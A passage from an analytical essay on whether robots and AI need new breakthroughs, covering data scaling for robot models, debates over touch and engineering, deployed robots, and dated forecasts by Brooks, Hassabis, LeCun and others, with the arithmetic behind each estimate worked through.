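where *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in pre-training, and *D*₀ and *α* are constants fitted to the task. If *α* were 0.1, ten times the data would reduce the error by about 21 percent. Unlike the formula for language models, this one has no floor. It can't hold indefinitely, because two people will fold the same shirt differently and no network can predict both exactly.

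The formula also predicts errors in movement rather than how often the robot succeeds. A gripper can follow the right path almost perfectly and still miss the button. Generalist says that success rates rose with more pre-training too, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

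Generalist's strongest results came in April 2026 with *GEN-1*. By then the company had more than 500,000 hours of data from people wearing recording devices as they worked. It used no robot data in pre-training, then added about an hour of it for each new task.

| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
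| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The company made these measurements itself, on three tasks it chose, and it says other tasks it tried did not reach 99 percent. It also showed a robot folding 200 boxes in a row without help. A robot that succeeded on exactly 99 percent of boxes would complete a run that long only about 13 percent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), so either the true rate was higher or the company showed one of its better runs.

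Whether a 99 percent success rate is good enough depends on how much a failure matters. GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, so it could fold at most about 300 an hour and would spoil about three. A packing department could probably accept that, but a household robot that dropped one plate in a hundred would break too many for most families.

In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* claimed that a robot could learn a task from one demonstration without changing its weights. The demonstration lasts 3 to 12 seconds and works like an example in a chatbot's prompt. Over ten tasks, the robot succeeded in 59 percent of attempts, and in 83 percent after brief further training on five minutes of data per task, gmagazine reports. IoT Tech News (2026) points out that the tasks were short and simple. Even so, people who want a new learning method should find this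 result the hardest to dismiss, because they often say present methods can't learn from one example.

Google DeepMind (2026) moved in the same direction when it announced new Gemini Robotics models on 30 July. One plans jobs that last several minutes and can coordinate a team of robots. Another runs on the robot itself, and the company says it can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. That claim is about how fast the model adapts and does not cover how often it then succeeds.

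Some developers may be able to skip much of robot training. According to the blog evjang, general language models can now do robot tasks without special preparation, and the company Robocurve has begun testing GPT-6 Astra this way. If the scores hold up, some of what robots need may already be in models that companies built for other purposes.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks general-purpose robots will take much longer than these companies suggest. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model.

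The editorial does not list the inputs, but common figures for text alone give the same answer. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole*. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. For 20 trillion tokens:

- 20 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 = 15.4 trillion words
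- 15.4 trillion words ÷ 300 = 51.3 billion minutes
- 51.3 billion minutes ÷ 525,960 minutes in a year = about 97,500 years

This reader never sleeps. At eight hours a day, the total would be nearly 300,000 years.

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots working together had collected in under a year. At that rate, matching the amount of data used to train language models would take 100,000 years, though he did not mean this as a forecast. He accepts Sutton's argument that learning from data will win in the end, but asks when. In an interview with UC Berkeley News, published in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said he did not expect capable humanoids within ten years.

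If Generalist's figures are right, the collection rate is already out of date. Half a million hours is 57 years of data. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would need about 1,700 more years to reach 100,000 years of data. But its total nearly doubled in the five months between its two announcements, and if it could somehow sustain that growth rate, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about five years.

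Goldberg could object that these hours are the wrong kind, because he wants video paired with a robot's own motion commands. Generalist's results suggest that recordings of people can replace most of this robot data, at least for short tasks at a bench. If independent tests confirm this, Goldberg has overestimated how much robot data the field needs.

Hours are a poor measure of robot data. Factories had more than four million industrial robots in 2023, according to itcanthink. If all of them ran day and night, they would produce 100,000 years of recordings in about nine days, but nearly all of it would show the same welding and painting. A general-purpose robot needs variety, and Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume.

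The newsletter's estimate is more hopeful. At 10 useful tokens a second, one robot would need more than 6,000 years of constant work to reach the target of 2 trillion tokens. Allowing for idle time and wasted recordings raises the estimate to 70,000 years. Using 1,000 robots would cut this to 70 years, and the newsletter assumes that simulated data and videos of people would each cut it by another factor of 10, to 0.7 years.

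The last two steps look wrong. If each year of robot data comes with 10 years of simulation and 10 years of video, the total is 21 times as much data, not 100 times, so the answer should be about 3.3 years. That would still be quick for what the newsletter calls a billion-dollar project, but the estimate holds only if simulation and video are as useful as real robot data.

Goldberg doubts that. Simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but badly for hands, because grip depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape that a simulator can't reproduce. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements in three dimensions from a flat picture. Remote operation gives accurate data, but eight hours of an operator's tedious work yields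 only eight hours of data.

### Putting engineering first

Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. A package-sorting robot might use a trained network to choose where to grip a parcel and ordinary geometry to move the arm there. If the arm has two half-metre segments and the parcel is 0.7 metres from the shoulder, the law of cosines gives an elbow angle of about 89 degrees. The robot can calculate this angle instead of learning it from thousands of attempts, and an engineer can check the calculation.

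Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Its machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. The company then used what it had learned from sorting to teach robots to stack packages, a rather different skill. Goldberg hopes robots can keep moving from one task to the next this way and gather more varied data as they do.

This is a sensible way to run a robot company, and customers pay for the data. It is less clear that it leads to a general-purpose robot. Ambi collects about 5.5 years of data per calendar year, more slowly than Generalist, and all of it is about packages. A robot in a mail depot would have to learn a great many adjacent skills before it could work in a kitchen.

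In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) later published it in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the speeches. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Tedrake's team had trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples. As the team added demonstrations of other tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

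Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them we may get "systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Billard said that robot data is scarce and that tasks vary endlessly. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted both data and models, because his robots had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

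The two sides were closer than the motion suggests. Tedrake said that robots would probably need both data and models, and that the work might take decades. He also thought that applying language models directly to robots wouldn't be enough, and that robots would need sensors for force and touch.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1970s, thinks touch is the main thing missing. He points out that machines learned speech, images and text only after engineers had put each into a suitable form. Speech programs, for example, typically cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using techniques telephone engineers developed to keep voices intelligible. Nothing similar exists for touch, because people have never needed to record, send or replay it.

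He then argues that human hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

Brooks concludes that companies won't give robots skilful hands by training them on video alone. Tesla and Figure, which both make humanoid robots, had announced in 2025 that they would train theirs mainly on videos of people at work.

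The match demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman did light the match, and she had spent her life doing such tasks with full sensation, so a machine that had never relied on touch might find another way. Brooks gives a better example in his reply to a reader. People can reach into a bag without looking, recognise several objects by feel and take out the one they want. No amount of video can help much with that, because a camera can't see inside the bag.

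Language models are the obvious precedent against Brooks's view. Many researchers, including Brooks, expected that a machine would need experience of the world to use language well, but text turned out to be enough, and he acknowledges how surprising this was. That doesn't show that video is enough to teach robots to use their hands, because a film of a hand leaves out most of what the hand is doing, whereas text is the complete product of writing.

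Generalist's results don't settle the question, because the company doesn't rely on video alone. According to tbreak, people can record its demonstrations with handheld grippers. Someone holding a gripper can feel an object resist or slip and adjust, so the movements contain some information about touch even if the device doesn't record touch directly. This supports Brooks's complaint about video but suggests that companies can address it without copying the human hand.

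Some researchers already collect touch data. Rus's laboratory records fingertip pressure, along with gaze and muscle movements, while volunteers chop vegetables. Brooks himself praises a group at MIT that attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that the wearer's fingers control the robot's. These datasets are small. Brooks would like companies to give universities some of the money they now spend on humanoids.

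More data of the right kind would therefore answer much of his objection, though he suspects that robots also have to learn something different. Most systems learn which movement to make in response to what they sense at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it. He does not know how to build a robot that works this way.

Patel observes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours and do useful work with it, despite having the robot's crude gripper and almost none of its sense of touch. This is evidence against Brooks's view, because any task an operator can do this way does not strictly require better hands. For such tasks, the robot mainly lacks the operator's ability to learn quickly. Sutskever would presumably agree.

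### Why walking robots need space

Brooks has a separate objection to humanoids that walk. When one starts to tip, powerful motors rapidly pump energy into its legs to keep it balanced. If it falls anyway, its legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby.

The safety of small humanoid robots is a poor guide to the safety of full-sized ones. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, so its legs carry eight times as much energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized robot while it is walking, which would prevent it from helping someone out of bed.

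More training data might make falls rarer, but it can't make a heavy metal leg harmless. Brooks thinks safer legs will need a new kind of mechanism, perhaps one that stores energy in springs and tendons as people do. A reader who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, replied that his company would have a version safe enough to work beside people in about 24 months. Wheels avoid most of the problem, and Brooks expects future "humanoids" to have them. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, so he has an interest in this argument, but that doesn't change the physics of a falling robot.

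### Robots already at work

Driverless taxis are the most advanced robots the public can use. Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987. A 2007 contest run by the American military research agency DARPA convinced many people that such cars were practical. In 2012 Brooks rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Waymo sold rides in five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

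Goldberg believes Waymo succeeded by combining trained networks with conventional engineering, though he says he heard this from others. The company also needed a good deal of human help. Brooks says it has three separate crews. One talks to passengers, another looks through a stuck car's cameras and tells it what to do, and the third, made up of gig workers, goes out to fix small problems such as a door left open.

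A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars relied on the staff who answer their requests. The cars could treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars blocked junctions (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. The fault was in how the company had organised its service, and fixing it did not require new science.

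Other working robots have needed different innovations, and several owe as much to simplifying the job as to making the machine more intelligent.

| Robot | What made it practical | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxi | Trained networks, conventional engineering and remote support | Advise stuck cars, help passengers, shut doors |
| Ambi package sorter | Trained networks and conventional motion planning | Step in when it drops a package, a few times an hour |
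| Brooks's warehouse robot | A new wheeled drive and a handlebar that workers can grab | Redirect it when they want to |
| Suction gripper for parcels | Soft packaging that suction cups can hold easily | Handle what it can't grip |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | A small, cheap body for a job that needs no hands | Clear the floor and carry it upstairs |

The robot vacuum cleaner is the biggest success by number. One of the companies Brooks founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The first Roomba went on sale in 2002, ten years before AlexNet, so it reached the market without deep learning.

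Packaging is an even better example of useful progress without an AI breakthrough. Shippers switched to soft packages partly because suction cups can pick them up quickly. But in most homes, people won't replace everything they own to suit a robot.

None of the machines in the table has a skilful hand. Brooks noted that most robot hands still had two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s, and that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry. The deployed robots are therefore evidence that companies can do a lot with existing methods if they choose the job carefully. They provide little evidence about whether those methods can produce a robot that does any job in any house.

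### What would prove Brooks wrong

Brooks has made dated forecasts since 2018. He reviewed them in July in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecast | Brooks's date | Progress, according to Brooks | What would count against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one | Such a robot in regular use before 2028 |
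| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Regular deliveries of this kind before 2028 |
| A robot that can move around almost any American home | Expensive product no earlier than 2030, affordable one no earlier than 2035 | No laboratory demonstration | A product on sale before those dates |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | No earlier than 2028 | Five major cities in 2025 | Service in 50 cities before 2028 |
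| Skilful robot hands, generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | None durable enough for industry | Arrival before 2030, or none by 2040 |

He has already declared his predictions about elderly care and deliveries correct, 18 months early. That seems safe, since to prove him wrong a company would have to go from no convincing demonstration to regular service by the end of 2027. He now expects both to take much longer than he first thought, and says the basic research needed for care robots has not been funded as he had hoped.

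Most of these forecasts are easier to get right than they appear. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never, so Brooks can be wrong only if progress is faster than he expects. Only the forecast about hands in the table could also be wrong because progress is too slow.

Human help could also make the result harder to judge. Brooks relaxed his taxi forecast to allow remote operators, but he complains that food-delivery robots need three people for every delivery. A company may well sell a household robot that calls a remote worker whenever it gets stuck. Brooks should say in advance whether such a robot would count.

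Brooks's newer forecast, that robot hands in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, needs a clearer test. Holson has suggested fifteen tasks for humanoids that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has a sleeve inside out and fastening a button, or cleaning peanut butter off their own hands. If a robot trained only on video could do most of these in an unfamiliar house by 2036, Brooks would be wrong about both the date and the need for touch data. If the robot succeeded only with sensitive fingertips and touch data recorded from them, he would have been too pessimistic about the date but right about the need for touch data.

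## What researchers forecast, and how earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts about the next breakthrough in AI are hard to check because people must first agree on what would count as one. Rodney Brooks's forecasts about robots are fairly easy to check by comparison, since people can see whether a machine carries packages indoors. Several well-known researchers have made forecasts about AI breakthroughs anyway, and enough time has passed to judge a few of them.

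### The forecasts and where they stand

Yann LeCun made one of the clearest forecasts at Davos in January 2025. He expected the LLM approach to last another three to five years, after which nobody sensible would use an LLM as the central part of an AI system. His forecast will have been wrong if the leading systems still have LLMs at their centre in January 2030.

Other researchers forecast when human-level AI will arrive, which gives some indication of how long they expect any missing ideas to take. Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. A month later, Ilya Sutskever told Patel that a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people was 5 to 20 years away.

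Sutskever also called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and told Patel that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell faster than ever in 2026. Unless new research caused most of that fall, he dated the end of the age of scaling too early.

Among laboratory leaders, Dario Amodei comes closest to expecting that AI needs no further breakthrough. In February 2026, he put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent, and his hunch was that it would take one to three years.

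In 2022 Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and proposed five tests. An AI system would have to follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus would lose if AI passed three of them. Musk did not take the bet. The mathematical test now looks within reach, since the Riemann proof of November 2026 was written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen is still hard for robots.

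| Who | When | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | January 2018 | A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027 | Came true if a new dominant topic counts; not yet if it takes a new basic method |
| Hassabis | 2018 | Perhaps 6 to 12 more breakthroughs needed | No date to check; he now says one or two |
| AI100 panel | 2021 | Deep learning's dominance might be ending | Wrong so far |
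| Marcus | May 2022 | No AGI by 2029 | Open |
| LeCun | January 2025 | A new approach replaces LLMs within three to five years | Open; LLMs still lead |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Several rivals to today's artificial neurons by 2036, but no clear winner | Open |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI in about ten years | Open |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | A humanlike learner in 5 to 20 years | Open |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A 90 percent chance of "a country of geniuses" within ten years | Open |
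| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Open |

### Hassabis's shrinking count

In 2018, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called deep learning "definitely not enough to solve AI" and thought the field might need "another dozen or half-a-dozen breakthroughs" like it, according to Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI*, which quotes an interview with TechRepublic. He later told Big Technology that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) dates that interview to January 2026.

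If Hassabis meant the same thing by "breakthrough" both times, the field had between four and eleven of them in about seven years. Even Scott Alexander's fairly generous list has only two landmarks after 2018, training chatbots on human ratings and having models write out their reasoning. So Hassabis must be counting smaller advances than Alexander does, or have decided that some of the ideas he thought were missing weren't needed.

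The latter probably explains part of the change. In 2018 he wanted DeepMind's systems to build up to mathematics, language and logic, and deep networks have since learned a great deal of all three. He also wanted systems to learn from much less data, and one of the main complaints about LLMs is still that they need too much.

Hassabis's recent list of what is missing includes continual learning, better memory and more efficient context windows. A context window is the text a model can take into account at once. Hassabis wants models to keep what is important instead of storing everything. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he also named reasoning and consistency in April 2026.

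Hassabis does not expect any of this to replace current methods. The AI Corner (2026) quotes him as saying that he can't imagine the present approach being a dead end, though there might be "one or 2 things missing on top of what we already know works". His view is closer to Amodei's than his talk of breakthroughs suggests. The two still differed on a panel at Davos, where Amodei emphasised AI systems that help build their successors. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis replied that this could work in coding and mathematics, but that researchers might still have to find the missing pieces themselves.

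His forecast has also moved earlier quickly. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, which meant 2030 to 2035. By October 2026, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it in two to three years, which means 2028 to 2029.

Progress with AI agents is part of the reason, according to Tom's Guide. But Hassabis also acknowledged in May that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may well believe his dates, but he also wants them to influence people, which matters when using them as evidence.

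The dates are also hard to reconcile with the pace of past breakthroughs. If two breakthroughs are missing and AGI is two to three years away, one must arrive every 12 to 18 months on average. The last three landmarks on Alexander's list came in 2017, 2022 and 2024, three and a half years apart on average. Hassabis could still be right if the missing ideas are smaller than those landmarks, or if his colleagues have already made progress on them that outsiders can't see.

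### Did language models fulfil Brooks's forecast?

On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that the "emergence of the generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would happen no earlier than 2023 and no later than 2027. He did not know what it would be, but he was sure that someone was already working on it and had published papers about it.

Six years later, Brooks (2024) said his forecast had come true. He wrote that LLMs were clearly the next big thing by March 2023, and that the key paper, on the transformer, dated from 2017. He admitted to some luck. A year before, he had thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and which Marcus favours. A Los Angeles Times columnist accepted Brooks's claim in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024).

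One commenter in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, called the forecast "clearly false". The commenter argued that an LLM is deep learning on a larger scale and that nobody in the field is looking past deep learning.

The disagreement comes from the wording. "Generally agreed upon" and "next big thing" describe what excites people in the field, while "beyond deep learning" sounds like a claim about the method.

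If Brooks was forecasting excitement, his forecast came true. LLMs became the main topic in AI in 2023, and the key paper was already public when he made the forecast. The only doubt is whether the excitement began slightly too early. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and Brooks says LLMs were in the public mind by December, weeks before his forecast period began.

This was harder to get right than it may seem. Suppose new big things arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and let *p* be the chance that five years pass without one. For Brooks to be right, none could arrive from 2018 to 2022, and at least one had to arrive from 2023 to 2027. The chance of both is

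*p* × (1 − *p*)

which can't exceed 25 percent at any rate of arrival. In Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, there is a list of past big things that we can use to estimate the rate. It includes neural networks, which he counts three times, and seven others, such as Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning. Ten in the 62 years from 1956 to 2018 is one every 6.2 years. That makes *p* about 0.45 and the chance of success about 25 percent. The list is incomplete and Brooks was not guessing at random, but he deserves some credit for the dates.

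If Brooks's forecast was about a new method, it has not come true yet. He writes in his January 2026 scorecard that LLMs are "built on top of" the networks used in deep learning. He also writes in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* that the promises of generative AI rest on deep learning. The forecast runs until the end of 2027, but it seems very unlikely to come true by then, because a new method would have to win general agreement in about a year, and papers about it would have to date from before 2018.

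His comments from January 2022, before he knew the outcome, are the best guide to what he meant. He wrote that the candidates then attracting interest as the next big thing, including transformers, all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he wrote, he would be "terribly disappointed" and probably have to give himself "a bad grade". The next big thing then came from transformers, but he gave himself a good grade. By his 2022 standard, he correctly predicted when the excitement would come but was wrong, at least so far, to expect a scientific advance beyond deep learning.

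Another commenter on Hacker News suggested that Brooks post his predictions on an independent platform such as Metaculus. That would stop him from grading his own forecasts, but someone would still have had to define "beyond deep learning" in 2018.

### Rivals to the artificial neuron

Brooks forecast in March 2025 that academic researchers would develop several alternatives to today's artificial neurons by 2036, with no clear winner among them. He repeated the forecast a few weeks later in a blog post, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

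The neuron he has in mind is the basic unit of a neural network, which had taken its standard form by 1960. It computes

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *a*)

where the *x* values are the inputs, the *w* values are the weights, *a* is an adjustable threshold and *f* limits the result to a certain range. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.6 and −0.4, and *a* is −0.1, the total is 0.3. The 1960 version would turn any positive total into 1. Modern units usually pass on a number that can vary continuously. Biological neurons are far more complicated, and neuroscientists have learned much about them since 1960.

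Brooks bases the forecast on how much money and memory leading models need. Training one takes billions of dollars, and its weights can fill more than a terabyte of memory, which is too much for a phone or an inexpensive robot. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to replace the artificial neurons, the way networks are organised, or the way they learn. But he thinks ten years is too short for any laboratory idea to become a clear winner.

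Companies that want cheaper models don't necessarily need a new kind of artificial neuron. They can distil a large model into a small one, improve its training data or design better chips. These methods are less risky than replacing the neuron, and they have already cut costs a great deal.

In practice, only a clear winner before 2036 would prove Brooks's forecast wrong. It would also fail if no serious candidates appeared, but that is unlikely, since he says such research has already started and he doesn't define how good a candidate must be.

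The new forecast also makes his 2018 one look less plausible as a claim about method. If no rival to the present artificial neuron has replaced it by 2036, the field can hardly have agreed on one by 2027. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because the next big thing could be something other than a neuron, such as a system of explicit rules.

Brooks and Hassabis make contradictory forecasts about continual learning, and the result should be known fairly soon. In 2018 Brooks forecast that an AI system for which no day is a repeat of another would not reach the level of a mouse before 2030. That forecast was still open in the list he published in July 2026. Hassabis expects AGI by 2029 and considers continual learning one of the things it needs. If Hassabis is right about both, Brooks's forecast will be wrong. Brooks is also far more pessimistic about the long run. He does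 not expect any robot before 2050 to understand people as well as a six-year-old does.

### What the AI100 panels expected

Brooks also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would run stories saying the era of deep learning was over. He marked this correct in January 2021, because publications such as The Economist had by then accepted that deep learning had been oversold. ChatGPT came out less than two years later. His forecast was about what journalists would write, so it could be right even though deep learning was about to become far more important.

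The AI100 panel's 2021 report suggested that deep learning's dominance might be coming to an end, but deep networks took over more of the field during the next five years. As with its doubts about common sense, the panel underestimated how far the existing method could go.

The 2026 panel's forecast is more cautious. The panel expects progress from smarter algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning, but it doesn't say that any of these will replace deep learning. Modest improvements to transformers could be enough to fulfil the whole forecast.

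That makes the 2026 forecast more likely to be right but less useful for deciding whether AI needs another breakthrough. The next panel, due in 2031, could test the forecast by comparing that year's best models with those of 2026. If the newer models are smaller and took less compute to train, the 2026 panel was right about the direction of progress. If they took a hundred times more compute, the panel probably underestimated scaling again.

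### What a survey of researchers found

The forecasters in the table are famous, and most of them have companies or reputations at stake. A survey can show whether less prominent researchers agree with them. In one included in the March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

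The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. They chose to take part rather than being randomly selected, and people at the companies that do the most scaling were a minority. The result is therefore good evidence that many academic researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The number of respondents is not a problem, since a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, far too small to put the majority in doubt.

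The question also combines several opinions, since Hassabis, who wants one or two additions to current methods, could give the same answer as Marcus, who wants a different foundation. The phrase "current AI approaches" was becoming unclear too. Reasoning models were only a few months old, and a respondent might have counted reinforcement learning as a current approach or as one of the new ideas that AI needed.

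The survey question was about AGI, not further growth, so the rapid progress since then doesn't prove the majority wrong. That progress might have changed some of their minds, but only a new survey with the same wording could show whether it did.

### The transformer wager

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a bet that avoids most of these problems. It concerns a single design and has a set date, and neither of them can grade it alone. Frankle was then chief scientist of the start-up MosaicML, and Rush was a professor at Cornell who also worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On their website, *Is Attention All You Need?*, Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. The stake was company shares, to go to a charity of the winner's choice.

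Rush had a good technical reason to expect a rival. Attention compares every word in a text with every other word, so a text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons, and one of 100,000 words needs about 10 billion. State-space models, one of the main alternatives, read the text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so a text 100 times longer takes only about 100 times as much work. But a fixed-size summary has to leave things out, which makes it harder to recover an exact detail from much earlier in the text.

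With less than a month left, Frankle looks almost certain to win, because nearly all leading language models are still transformers. The main uncertainty is what counts as "Transformer-like". Some developers now build hybrids that keep a few attention layers and replace the rest with state-space layers. If a hybrid led the benchmarks, Frankle and Rush could disagree about whether the remaining attention layers were enough to make it Transformer-like. The largest companies also publish little about the design of their best models, so judges may be unable to verify part of the answer.

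A win for Frankle would show that the transformer kept its lead in language for nine and a half years after its publication. Developers added human ratings, tool use and reasoning to transformers in that time, so the win wouldn't show that AI progressed without new ideas. It also wouldn't prove that attention is the best possible design. Companies have built their chips and software around it, so a better design might have lost for the reasons Hooker describes.

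A win for Rush would have shown that researchers could replace the field's most successful design within ten years. Altman bet on a change of about that size when he spoke of another new architecture. But by Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 count, the new design would have been one more application of deep learning.

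## Whether new ideas will come faster or slower

The outcome of Frankle and Rush's bet depends on a single day in January 2027. Someone planning a research programme would also want to know the chance of a breakthrough within the next three or ten years. In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander offered a simple way to estimate that chance.

### Estimating the wait

Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has gone on for a while will probably go on for about as long again. If the last breakthrough came *T* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

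*T*/(*T* + *t*)

The formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next. If the whole gap has length *G*, the fraction that has already passed, *T*/*G*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait will be longer than *t* if *G* is greater than *T* + *t*, which happens when that fraction is below *T*/(*T* + *t*). Since all fractions are equally likely, the chance of this is also *T*/(*T* + *t*).

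The median wait is *T*, because the chance of still waiting is one half when *t* = *T*. At the 25th percentile, that chance is three quarters, so *T* + *t* = 4*T*/3 and *t* = *T*/3. The table uses Alexander's dates, counted from 2026.

| Last breakthrough | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years | 24% |
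| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 36% |
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years | 71% |

Alexander was answering people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He argued that even if it does, they should allow a 25 percent chance that an advance as big as the transformer or deep learning arrives within three to five years. People who think LLMs will be enough expect AGI in about the same time.

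He did not work out what happens if reasoning models count as a breakthrough, although this choice changes the answer more than anything else in the calculation. If they were the last breakthrough, we should expect another by about 2028, but if only deep learning counts, we should expect to wait until about 2042. We can't use the formula to decide which assumption is right.

The assumption about timing is also doubtful, especially soon after a breakthrough. One month after a major discovery, the formula gives an even chance of another within a month, which is implausible. The figures for reasoning models have a milder form of this problem.

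The formula also takes no account of any gap except the current one. On Alexander's list, 43 years passed between networks with several layers in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1969 the formula would have given a 75 percent chance of another breakthrough within six years. In 2009 it would have given about a 2 percent chance of one within a year. These dates don't refute the formula, because it is bound to do badly near the ends of an unusually long gap, but they do show how little anyone should rely on it at a particular moment.

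Even a correct estimate would cover only the size of the next advance, not what it would improve. The next idea as big as the transformer might make models far cheaper to run but still leave them unable to learn on the job. So if AGI needs a particular idea, the chance of getting it is lower than the table suggests.

Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula implies. Easy discoveries run out, but fields usually gain researchers as they grow, and he believes the two effects roughly cancel. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and he expects AI systems to become researchers too.

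### Whether laboratories could switch quickly

Alexander also argues that the timing of the next paradigm may hardly matter. In his view, laboratories have no reason to risk a new method while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they "already have lying around". He expects one of these to work and progress to continue from where LLMs stopped.

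He also expects the new method to spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he says most of that time went into building larger systems. Laboratories now have the computers, so they could train a new kind of model at full size almost at once.

The argument about computers is convincing, but his own list of landmarks suggests that the five-year delay had more than one cause. The list includes training on human ratings as a separate advance in 2022, and that training is part of what made ChatGPT useful. A new paradigm might need similar additions, which nobody can buy in advance the way they can buy computers.

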